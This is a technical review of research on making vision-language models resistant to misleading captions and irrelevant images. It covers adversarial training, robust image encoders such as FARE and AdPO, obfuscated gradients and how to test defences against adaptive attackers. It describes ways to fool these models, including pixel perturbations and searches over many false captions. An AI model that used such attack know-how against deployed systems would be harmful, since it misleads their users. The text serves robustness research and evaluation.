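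After the full training, InstructBLIP scored 93.7% with a misleading description and 89.8% with an unrelated fact. A model that ignored the text would score about the same with both, so the difference may be another sign that training on false captions teaches a model to reject the option the caption names.

### A forty-point rise with nothing added

The full method's largest gain was on Food-101 photographs with nothing added, so it has little to do with resisting irrelevant material. InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy on these photographs was 67.9% before training, 55.5% after training on the augmented set, 93.2% with PGD and 95.6% with the full method. On ARC-Challenge with random pixels, its accuracy was 33.7% before training and 27.3% after training on the augmented set, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It was 50.1% with PGD and 57.6% with the full method.

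Cai and colleagues cite the drop on Food-101 as evidence that augmentation alone generalises poorly. But the same augmented model scored 98.5% on Mini-ImageNet and 75.0% on OpenBookQA. Its near-chance score on ARC-Challenge is surprising, because OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge both consist of multiple-choice science questions. The model may have learned patterns specific to the layout of the training questions, or it may have given answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept.

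The untrained model's results also suggest that the program could not read some of its answers. With an unrelated fact, the model scored 20.1% on Food-101, which is below the 25% expected from guessing if those questions have four options. An unrelated fact doesn't favour any wrong option, so distraction alone should not push accuracy below chance. Cai and colleagues do not report the share of unreadable answers, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

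An unlucky training run is another possible explanation. Cai and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.1 points over repeated experiments, which would be surprisingly small if the models were retrained each time. The models always output their most likely answer, so the figure probably describes repeated tests of the same trained model.

PGD seems to have helped InstructBLIP avoid whatever went wrong. The image encoder and Q-Former were frozen in every version, so the language model always had the information needed to recognise the food. The gain shows that training can greatly change how well the model uses that information on a new dataset, which is useful but different from resisting a distraction. Augmentation did not cause this damage in LLaVA, whose accuracy rose slightly on both new datasets.

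### A small cost to the strongest model

The full method lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 85.6% to 84.1% when the irrelevant image was random pixels, and by 1.0 to 1.9 points when it was an unrelated photograph, a black canvas or a white canvas. Accuracy rose only with screenshots, from 79.6% to 82.6%. For this model, the training helps on such questions only if the irrelevant images are distracting enough.

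On OpenBookQA, Qwen's accuracy with random pixels rose from 85.9% to 90.9%. This gain and the loss on a similar set of science questions suggest that the model became more familiar with OpenBookQA without getting better at science. Training on LLaVA-Instruct instead of its own instruction data could also have made it lose some of its original ability.

The gap between a model's best and worst scores across the five kinds of image measures resistance separately from general accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the full method reduced this gap from 6.3 points to 1.6 for Qwen and from 2.9 to 0.8 for LLaVA. By this measure, both models became more resistant, even though Qwen's accuracy fell on four of the five kinds of image. Augmentation alone widened LLaVA's gap to 4.0 points.

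It is unclear how much of Qwen's loss comes from augmentation, because the paper gives the augmented model's result with random pixels as 82.9% in one table and 85.0% in another. The second table also gives 82.9% for a photograph, so the lower figure in the first may have been copied from the wrong column.

### Answers in the model's own words

These tests are all multiple choice. To test free-form answers, Cai and colleagues used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The full method raised accuracy from 19.7% to 32.4% for InstructBLIP-7B, from 49.8% to 51.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 81.4% to 84.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

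The gains on TextVQA are reassuring because the training tasks that involve perturbations are all multiple choice, and a model could have lost some of its ability to write an answer. But TextVQA does not test resistance to an irrelevant modality, because the answer depends on both the question and the photograph. The comparison includes only the models before fine-tuning and the full method, so the gains may come from the ordinary visual questions in the training mix or, for InstructBLIP, from the captions of images with writing in them that its mix also contained.

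### The missing comparisons

The tests on new disturbances and datasets don't include a model trained with random noise, or one trained with augmentation and the consistency loss but no PGD. These controls would show how much of the protection against unfamiliar material depends on PGD. The Food-101 tests with misleading descriptions also leave out the version with PGD alone, so it is unclear which part of the full method raised LLaVA's score from 40.2% to 69.0%.

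Results with PGD alone, where they exist, can't isolate the effect of the gradient, because PGD also adds random noise and shifts the balance of tasks. The improvement from 63.7% to 69.7% on MMLU is good evidence for the training procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show that choosing perturbations with the gradient caused the improvement.

### Can adversarial training increase reliance on spurious features?

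Work on image classifiers suggests that adversarial training could make a model more vulnerable to spurious inputs. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often makes a classifier rely more on the background of a photograph.

They explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Core features determine the right answer, while spurious features merely tend to accompany them. An attacker with budget ε can shift the model's prediction by at most

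ε × ‖θ‖_q

where θ is the list of weights and q depends on the attacker's limit. If ε limits the norm of the whole perturbation, ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If ε limits each feature separately, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

If a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data, a model will make the same predictions on that data whether it puts a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each.

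- With a limit on the whole perturbation, the attacker can shift the first model's prediction by ε and the second's by ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71ε. Using the spurious feature makes the attack 29% weaker.
- With a limit on each feature, the attacker can shift both predictions by ε, so the spurious feature offers no advantage.
- If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of one third on it gives the same predictions. The attacker can then shift a model that uses only this feature by 0.33ε, even with a limit on each feature.

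Adversarial training can favour a spurious feature because using it alongside core features forces the attacker to divide a limited perturbation among them, or because the feature is too large for a small perturbation to disguise. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for an object and its background but not for an object and its colour.

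Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, trained with PGD on ImageNet. Training limited the size of the whole perturbation for ten networks and the change to each pixel for the other ten. The researchers used ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds, to compare accuracy on backgrounds from images of the same class with accuracy on random ones. The gap was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks with a whole-perturbation limit and five of the ten with a per-pixel limit. In the ResNet50 with the largest whole-perturbation limit, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary ResNet50.

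When noise and blur damaged both objects and backgrounds, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their accuracy on ordinary images. They lost more on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, so general fragility doesn't seem to explain the result.

Later work partly supports the finding. In *ObjectCompose* (2024), adversarially trained ResNets lost accuracy when backgrounds changed in ordinary ways, but training with larger perturbations made them more robust to adversarially chosen backgrounds. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites research showing that models' reliance on spurious features depended more on the training data than on the training method. If this holds for multimodal models, the hand-perturbed copies may matter more than PGD.

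Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that adversarial perturbations can increase a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature instead of reducing it. They trained a linear classifier on clean synthetic data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. Reliance on the spurious feature increased when that feature was strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the core feature. With a limit on how much each feature could change, the perturbations could reduce that reliance if the correlation was moderate or the core feature was easier to learn. Standard adversarial training gave similar results on the same kind of data, but real images remain untested because it is hard to measure how easy each of their features is to learn.

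### What the mask changes

Moayeri and colleagues describe an attacker that can damage the core features, which pushes the model to rely on others. In theory, the multimodal defence avoids this by masking the relevant modality, so that PGD can perturb only the irrelevant one. If all the features in the irrelevant modality are spurious, the attacker can shift the linear model's prediction by at most ε × ‖θ_S‖_q, where θ_S contains only the weights on those features. Setting these weights to zero makes the attack harmless without reducing accuracy, because the core features determine the answer. This follows from the formula of Moayeri and colleagues, although they did not study masks.

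The LLaVA-1.5-7B model trained without a mask fits this account, since training left it slightly more sensitive to these unfamiliar disturbances. On OpenBookQA, replacing random pixels with a screenshot lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 12.2 before training. On Caltech-101, form text lowered it by 4.6 points, up from 4.2. With the mask, the drops were less than one point. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because removing the mask also made PGD perturb the ordinary visual questions.

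The mask can't protect against spurious cues inside the relevant modality, such as the street behind a fire hydrant. PGD leaves the photograph unchanged, so training neither encourages nor discourages reliance on the street. Cai and colleagues report no tests with changed backgrounds.

Fine-tuning can reduce reliance on spurious cues, including types not used in training. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B on examples of spurious correlations and tested them on types left out of training. As the training data covered more types, both models improved on the unseen ones but became less accurate on examples without a spurious cue. The researchers suspect the models partly learned new shortcuts.

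## Does the method protect against a deliberate attacker?

Cai and colleagues do not test their trained models against a deliberate attacker. They choose their captions, photographs and screenshots without using the trained model, whereas an attacker would search for the input that most harms that model's performance. They describe AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on image classifiers, as a reliable benchmark, but do not run it. They call adversarial perturbation a "practical but partial solution".

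The method probably gives little protection when an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph that the question depends on. Training leaves the image encoder frozen, and in a closely related experiment, even training on attacked photographs failed to protect a model with a standard encoder. It is harder to guess how the models would handle an attacked photograph accompanying a text question, or false captions written specifically to fool them.

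### From pixels to embeddings

Attackers can usually choose the images and text that a model receives, but they can't change its embeddings directly. Work on image attacks therefore limits the change to each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file. A bound of 4/255 lets each value move by at most four steps, a change that is hard to see.

The multimodal defence uses PGD to perturb embeddings rather than pixels, changing each coordinate by at most 0.001 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training within that limit would cover a pixel attack only if the encoder and projector turned every small change in the pixels into a change in the embeddings that also stayed within it.

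That is unlikely, because an attacker can choose the direction of every pixel change so that their effects on an embedding coordinate add up. To a first approximation, the largest possible change in coordinate j is

pixel bound × Σ |slope of coordinate j with respect to pixel value i|

LLaVA-1.5-7B takes images of 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 values in total. At a bound of 4/255, or about 0.016, the slopes would have to average less than 0.0000002 to keep the coordinate within 0.001, and ordinary training does nothing to make them that small.

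*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured how much attacks change an image's features. It used the LLaVA-1.5-7B design with its usual image encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. After the projector, the features of clean and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

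A rough calculation shows that such a shift doesn't fit inside PGD's limit. If a clean image embedding has length ‖v‖, the nearest vector with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to it lies at a distance of

√(1 − 0.53²) × ‖v‖ ≈ 0.85 × ‖v‖

An embedding has 4,096 coordinates, so changing each by at most 0.001 moves the embedding by at most 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064. The attacked image would be within that distance only if ‖v‖ were below about 0.075, which means a typical coordinate of about 0.001. The random noise that starts each PGD search would then be almost as large as the embedding. The attacked image is therefore almost certainly far outside the region PGD explores.

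The mask leaves a second gap, because on a question about a photograph PGD perturbs only the text and never the image that an attacker would alter. Protection is more plausible when the question is answerable from the text and the attacker controls an irrelevant image. A model that completely ignored the image would be safe from any change to its pixels. Training with blank canvases and unrelated photographs pushes the model toward ignoring such images, but an attacker would look for embeddings unlike any in the training data.

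### Training on attacked photographs can also fail

The closest evidence is an experiment in which Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA model on attacked photographs. They trained the projector and left the CLIP encoder unchanged, as in the multimodal defence, but they trained small additions to the language model instead of all its weights. The training attacks used three steps of PGD and changed the pixels by up to 4/255.

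The training made the model worse on every measure. Its average CIDEr score on two captioning benchmarks fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on clean images. CIDEr rates a caption by its similarity to captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100. Average accuracy on four sets of visual questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack tested, at 8/255, the trained model scored zero on both tasks.

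This result is evidence against the idea that a language model can learn to correct for a pixel attack that fools its encoder. After the attack, the information needed for the answer may no longer reach the later layers in a form they can use. If training on the attacks themselves didn't help, training on changes of 0.001 to the embeddings is unlikely to. The result is weaker evidence about text questions with an irrelevant image, because the captions and answers in this experiment depended on the picture.

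### Repairing the encoder

Most defences against pixel attacks therefore retrain the encoder. An influential one is FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024). It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder, φ_org, and trains a new encoder, φ, with the objective

min over φ of E [ max over attacked images x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ_org(x)‖² ]

FARE searches for the small pixel change that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image, then trains the new encoder to bring its output back toward those features. It needs no labels or captions, and developers can put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA model without retraining the rest.

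Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, train the encoder through the answers of a language model. Their method adapts preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. A small multimodal model describes a clean image and an attacked version of it. The description of the clean image, y_w, is the preferred response, and the description of the attacked image, y_l, is the rejected one. The main loss is

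−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x′) / π_ref(y_l | x′)] )

Here π is the current model's probability for a description, and π_ref is the probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the ratios. The loss falls as the good description of the clean image becomes more likely and the bad description of the attacked image becomes less likely.

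This loss doesn't require a correct description of the attacked image, so a second term trains the model to produce y_w given x′. This term weights each token by the probability the model already gives it, so the gradient for a token with a probability of 1% is a hundredth of the usual size. Liu's group chose this weighting to prevent overfitting, but the model also learns very little from the term where an attack has succeeded completely.

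The group trained the encoder on ImageNet photographs, using 10-step PGD and a bound of 2/255. They then moved it into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the whole model with 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. The table gives scores on 500 images per benchmark, with CIDEr for COCO captions and accuracy for VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
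|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

AdPO barely reduces performance on clean images, but a change of 4/255 still halves its accuracy on VQAv2. In a separate test, the attacker tried to make the model produce one of five chosen sentences. All 100 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, three succeeded with FARE and none with AdPO. The difference between FARE and AdPO is too small to mean much, since a defence that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 100 attempts.

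In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add captions to FARE's approach. Their method, DAFT, keeps FARE's loss, which is the squared distance between the attacked image's features and the original CLIP features of the clean image. To counter attacks that break the match between image and text, DAFT adds a second loss that pulls the attacked image's features towards its own caption and away from the most similar caption of another image in the batch. In tests at 2/255, including some with the encoder placed in LLaVA-1.5-7B, they report that DAFT does better than FARE under attack on classification, captioning and visual question answering.

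ProEAT, a 2025 defence, trains against attacks on images and text together. It concentrates the training on the projector and aims to prevent jailbreaks rather than wrong answers to ordinary questions.

### Adversarial pretraining at scale

FARE, AdPO and DAFT all start from an ordinary CLIP encoder and make it robust afterwards. Malik and colleagues instead took public encoders that other groups had already trained against pixel attacks, and trained LLaVA models that use them. ViT-B/16 was trained only on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained to match images with text from a very large web dataset. AdvXL-G had similar pretraining, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet labels.

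The table shows average scores on the two captioning benchmarks and the four sets of visual questions, with all attacks at 8/255. The simple attack runs 100 steps of APGD against one correct answer. The strong attack tries several correct answers and then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Simple attack | Strong attack | Questions, clean | Simple attack | Strong attack |
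|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

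AdvXLCLIP-L does best by a wide margin. It has the same size and design as the CLIP encoder that FARE retrained, so its advantage doesn't come from a bigger network. Malik's group concludes that large-scale multimodal adversarial pretraining, rather than scale alone, is the critical factor.

The results suggest that this pretraining helps as a whole, but they don't show which parts of it matter. ViT-B/16 was trained only on labeled images, but it is also smaller and had far less data. None of the encoders had web-scale adversarial training on images alone, so the effect of the captions remains uncertain. AdvXLCLIP-L did better than AdvXL-G, which had extra training on ImageNet labels. This suggests that learning to classify can damage features that a language model needs.

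The last row shows that training the language model on attacks helps once the encoder is robust. It raised accuracy on visual questions by 4.3 points under the strong attack but lowered it by 2.5 points on clean images. Training the encoder further at the same time lowered the captioning score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

The multimodal defence divides its training in a way that would let developers install a robust encoder, keep it frozen, and then fine-tune the projector and language model to ignore spurious inputs. Neither group tried this combination. A robust encoder alone would not stop a false caption, because the caption changes no pixels.

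Robust encoders can also make a model less reliable on clean photographs. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, the original CLIP model had an average F1 score of 86.4, compared with 77.1 for the FARE model and 84.8 for the adversarially trained AdvXLCLIP-L model. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds.

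### Must a robust encoder stay close to CLIP?

The language model was trained on CLIP's original features, so FARE and DAFT keep the new encoder's output close to them. A developer can then replace the encoder without retraining the rest of the model. Wang's group also argues that staying close to the original features protects against overfitting, because the attacked images come from one dataset and the encoder has to work on many others.

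Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits robustness. They extend the criticism to AdPO because it also fine-tunes an encoder that must fit an existing model, although its loss has no explicit term for closeness. When they retested AdPO under their strong attack, it did better than FARE, but both remained similarly limited. Their own models have no such constraint and score about 28 CIDEr points and 12 accuracy points higher than FARE under that attack.

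That comparison changes too many things to settle the dispute. AdvXLCLIP-L had much more adversarial training than FARE, and Malik's group trained a new LLaVA model around it. With the same amount of data, FARE might catch up even if it kept the closeness term.

Their own diagnostic test also suggests that an encoder's features can closely match CLIP's on clean images and still keep some robustness. Before building the full models, they trained a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's features for the same clean images. The mapped features of the AdvXL encoders still classified images well under a weak attack of 10 steps at 1/255.

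FARE's objective doesn't rule it out either. If one attacked image lies within the pixel bound of two clean photographs, the new encoder can't match both sets of original features, so some error must remain. But ordinary photographs of different things are hardly ever within 8/255 of each other at every pixel. A large enough encoder could in principle reproduce CLIP's clean features for every allowed attack, and FARE's limits seem more likely to come from a shortage of data or capacity than from the closeness term. Researchers could test this by training the same encoder on the same attacked images with and without that term, then building a new LLaVA model around each version.

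### A consistency penalty that failed

FARE's captioning score falls from 39.0 under the simple attack to 13.0 under the strong one, although both attacks are allowed to change the pixels by the same amount. On visual questions, the gap between FARE and AdvXL-G grows from 1.7 points to 8.2. A weak attack can therefore make a defence look better than it is and hide most of the difference between two defences.

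The history of adversarial logit pairing, which uses a penalty much like the consistency loss, gives a stronger reason for caution. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They trained an image classifier on clean and attacked images and penalised differences between its logits for the two versions of each image. They reported that accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack rose from 1.5% to 27.9%.

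Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye published *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.6% with a PGD attack that used many more steps but no larger pixel changes. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that the training sometimes made it bumpier close to the image, where an attack with few steps could get stuck but a longer one could still succeed.

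A consistency penalty can produce this effect because training measures agreement only at the points its own search reaches. The model can lower the penalty either by giving stable answers throughout the allowed region or by changing the loss surface so that a search of a few steps no longer finds the points where its answers change, and the two look the same during training.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the general problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defence can make gradients vanish, randomise them or break them with a step that has no useful slope. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail even though harmful inputs still exist nearby. The researchers found this effect in seven of the nine defences they examined from one machine-learning conference, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

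The multimodal defence's PGD steps shrink with the gradient, so training can lower the loss on perturbed inputs just by making the gradient smaller, without making the model more robust. There is no evidence that this happened in the trained models, but measuring accuracy under fixed captions and photographs can't rule it out.

The consistency loss differs from adversarial logit pairing in ways that may matter. It compares probabilities rather than logits, its published weight is very small, and it is used alongside a loss on the correct answer for every perturbed copy. Cai's group aims to reduce the effect of irrelevant material and doesn't claim security against attackers. The comparison with adversarial logit pairing is a reason to run stronger attacks, but it doesn't show that the method would fail as badly.

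### What would a fair test need?

To test this, the attacker would have to use the gradients of the fine-tuned model. A perturbation computed on the original LLaVA might fail on the trained version only because the two models' weights differ. The attack also has to account for any other protection in place. When Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence for ordinary models, they let the attack average its loss over many noisy copies of each image. The noise still helped a great deal, but they say the protection doesn't extend to an attacker who adapts fully to the noise.

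They also retested a defence that adds warnings or random sentences to the prompt. Earlier work had reported that it helped against the simple attack, but against the strong attack it helped models with the ordinary CLIP encoder only slightly.

An evaluator could start with the perturbation that the defence trains on, attacking the irrelevant embeddings within 0.001 for hundreds of steps, using the sign of the gradient and several random starts. If accuracy dropped well below its level under the two-step search, the training would not have worked even within the bound it used. Repeating the attack at larger bounds would show how quickly the protection fades.

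Larger bounds normally also help test whether the attack works. Any ordinary classifier should fail once an attacker can change its input without limit, so high accuracy at a very large bound suggests that the attack is broken. This test doesn't work when the attack changes only the irrelevant modality, because a perfect model would ignore that modality at every bound. The evaluator should therefore also run the same attack code on the relevant modality, where accuracy has to collapse eventually.

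Pixel attacks need to pass through the whole model, including the frozen encoder. Bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would allow comparison with the robust encoders. An evaluation should report attacks on the photograph in an image question separately from attacks on an irrelevant photograph beside a text question, because the method has a plausible chance of working only in the second case.

Attacks through text require a different search. For each photograph, a language model could write many false captions that support each wrong option, and the evaluator would keep the one that most lowers the trained model's probability for the right answer. The captions would need a maximum length and must not change the question or its options. Someone would also have to check that the photograph is still enough to determine the answer.

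Such a search could find far more failures than a test with one caption per photograph. Suppose each false caption has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model on a given question. An attacker who tries up to 100 captions would then succeed on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the questions. Real failures probably cluster on the hardest photographs, which would lower the figure, but we can't tell by how much from average accuracy alone.

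LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 69.0% on the Food-101 test with misleading descriptions. An attacker could reuse those descriptions, so the model's accuracy against the most harmful descriptions on that test can be no higher than 69.0%.

Each question should count as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every attack, because an attacker needs just one that works. The test should also include the versions trained with hand-made perturbations alone and with random noise. If they did as well as the full method, the gradient search would have added nothing to the model's security. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about four points, so detecting small differences between versions would require larger samples and several training runs.

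## What does the training cost, and how does it compare with other remedies?

The full method adds two to four hours to fine-tuning runs that otherwise take 1.5 to 10 hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs. The finished model is the same size as before, so it needs no extra computation after training. By contrast, a larger model or a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning increases the computation needed for every answer.

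Cai and colleagues also tested several other remedies, but false captions still lowered accuracy with each of them. They did not test reinforcement learning, which has done better than supervised tuning on the related problem of questions that contradict the picture.

### Hours on eight GPUs

The table gives training times in hours.

| Model | Supervised tuning | With consistency loss | With PGD | Full method |
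|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.5 | 1.5–1.75 | 3–3.5 | 3.5–4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 4–4.5 | 6–6.5 | 6–6.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10 | 10–11 | 13–14 | 13–14 |

The full method takes 2.3 to 2.7 times as long as supervised tuning for the smallest model, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long for the largest.

The times are probably for one PGD step, although the main results for the LLaVA models seem to use two. Each extra step adds half an hour for the two smaller models and an hour for the largest. With two steps, the full method would then take 6.5 to 7 hours for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 14 to 15 hours for the 13-billion-parameter version.

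"Supervised tuning" here probably means training on the augmented set, as it does elsewhere in the paper. If so, the comparison leaves out the training time added by the hand-perturbed copies. They could make training up to 50% longer if they enlarge each batch from eight examples to twelve.

The consistency loss adds much less training time than PGD and works just as well on familiar disturbances. Trained with the KL version of the loss and no PGD, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 98.9% on Mini-ImageNet with a misleading description and 81.3% on OpenBookQA with an unrelated photograph. The full method, which took about two more hours to train, scored 98.7% and 81.0%. Any benefit from adding PGD would have to be on unfamiliar material, where Cai and colleagues did not test the version without it.

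### Counting passes through the model

A forward pass computes the model's output from its input, and a backward pass computes gradients. Let f and b be the number of arithmetic operations that each pass takes, respectively, for one example. Supervised tuning runs each pass once per example, for a total of f + b operations.

For N steps of PGD, Cai and colleagues count N extra forward passes. Training then uses both the clean and the perturbed version of each example, which they count as two forward passes and one backward pass. The cost relative to supervised tuning is

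(Nf + 2f + b) / (f + b)

If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the ratio for N steps is (N + 4) / 3, or 1.67 for one step and 2 for two.

This count leaves out two backward passes. PGD needs the gradient with respect to the embeddings, which requires backpropagating through every layer of the language model. Cai and colleagues treat this computation as negligible because it produces no weight gradients. They also count one backward pass for the doubled batch, although the clean and perturbed versions each need their own.

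The corrected estimate below is our own derivation. A backward pass costs about 2f because it does two jobs of similar size: it carries the gradient from layer to layer, and it computes the gradient for each layer's weights. PGD needs only the first job, which costs about f, so each step costs 2f including its forward pass. The final update costs 2f + 2b, or 6f. The ratio becomes

(2Nf + 6f) / 3f = (2N + 6) / 3

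which is 2.67 for one step and 3.33 for two.

This estimate assumes that PGD perturbs every example, but it apparently skips the ordinary visual questions. If it perturbs a share p of the batch, the ratio is

1 + p × (2N + 3) / 3

In a batch of twelve, PGD would perturb eight examples, so training with one PGD step would take 2.11 times as much compute as supervised tuning, and two steps would take 2.56 times as much. In a batch of eight, it would perturb four, and the ratios would be 1.83 and 2.17. All four ratios are higher than the paper's figures for the same number of steps.

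### Why measured times can hide the extra work

Only the largest model supports Cai and colleagues' statement that the measured increase is much smaller than their formula predicts. Training it with PGD took 13 to 14 hours, compared with a predicted 16.7. LLaVA-1.5-7B took 6 to 6.5 hours, compared with a predicted 6.7, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B took 3 to 3.5 hours, longer than the predicted 2.5. The corrected formula gives 3.2 hours for Qwen2.5-VL-3B if PGD takes one step and perturbs two thirds of the batch.

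They attribute the savings to "forward-only passes", but PGD can't get its gradient from a forward pass alone. A more likely explanation is the way they fitted the models into memory. They used DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which divides the data structures used in training among the GPUs, and moved some of these structures to main memory (CPU offloading). The GPUs may then spend much of their time waiting for data or for the CPU to update the weights. PGD adds calculation but no extra weight updates, so the total time grows by a smaller proportion than the calculation does.

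If the GPUs spent seven of the 13-billion-parameter model's ten hours waiting and three calculating, multiplying only the calculation time by 2.11 raises it to 6.3 hours and the total to 13.3, which is within the measured range. The seven hours are assumed because the paper doesn't report how long the GPUs waited. PGD may also add waiting time if the weights have to be moved again for each step.

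If this explanation is right, a developer with enough GPU memory to avoid offloading would finish training sooner, but PGD would increase the training time by a larger percentage, perhaps closer to the increase for the smallest model.

### Asking the model to reason

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction, which requires no training. Cai and colleagues told models to think step by step about the image, the question and whether anything is misleading before answering. The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, first without and then with a misleading description.

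| Model | No instruction | Step-by-step instruction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 / 43.5 | 81.7 / 28.9 | 98.6 / 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 / 73.0 | 92.9 / 62.8 | 98.5 / 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9 / 94.9 | 92.3 / 88.2 | 99.3 / 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 / 96.3 | 99.1 / 91.4 | 99.6 / 99.5 |

The instruction made all four models less accurate, with or without the misleading description. When the description was present, the instruction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 43.5% to 28.9%. The description reduced the model's accuracy by 51.8 points without the instruction and 52.8 with it, so the instruction mainly made the model worse at the task in general, not more easily distracted.

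The prompt's wording may partly explain its poor results. It ends with the instruction to "only write the final answer on a separate line", which could lead some models to leave out their reasoning. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on OpenBookQA with random pixels also fell from 62.4% to 38.8%. The drop is large enough to suggest that the scoring program could not read some answers. The results show that this prompt fails, but a simpler instruction to ignore the text or the image might do better.

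Models trained to reason are also vulnerable. With a misleading description, R1-OneVision-7B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 96.5% to 84.7% on Caltech-101, while the original Qwen model fell only from 99.1% to 97.2%. An unrelated photograph lowered the reasoning model's OpenBookQA score from 81.2% to 77.6%, a smaller drop than the original model's, from 85.9% to 77.5%. Cai and colleagues found that the reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes identified irrelevant material but often used it as evidence and gave long, made-up interpretations of it.

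In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in five other reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A misleading caption placed before questions about counting and the positions of objects substantially lowered accuracy. Accuracy partly recovered when the caption ended with a note that it might be wrong. The models also gained little from their reasoning on ordinary questions, where suppressing it changed accuracy by less than 2.3 points in 23 of 25 comparisons.

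To see whether the models were unsure, Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option. With a misleading caption, the models chose it on average for only 0.3% to 9.9% of questions, and their accuracy fell slightly. Commercial reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted misleading captions better but still made some mistakes. For example, one called a cooler in the picture a "bucket" to match the caption. Reasoning may help in some models, but the gap could also come from other differences in their training.

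### Better visual features, or more practice with photographs

Another approach is to give the language model better information about the image. Interleaved Mixture-of-Features (I-MoF) combines the output of CLIP with that of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it slightly improved ordinary visual question answering but did not make the model more resistant to misleading text. When the text was misleading, the model's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell 23.8 points with I-MoF, from 93.9% to 70.1%, and 22.6 points without it.

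The result was a little better on Caltech-101, where accuracy with misleading text was 80.9% with I-MoF and 77.4% without it. But on MMLU, the most harmful image lowered accuracy by 7.1 points with I-MoF and by 1.0 point without it. Better visual features can make the right answer clearer, but neither they nor robust image encoders teach the language model when to ignore text or images.

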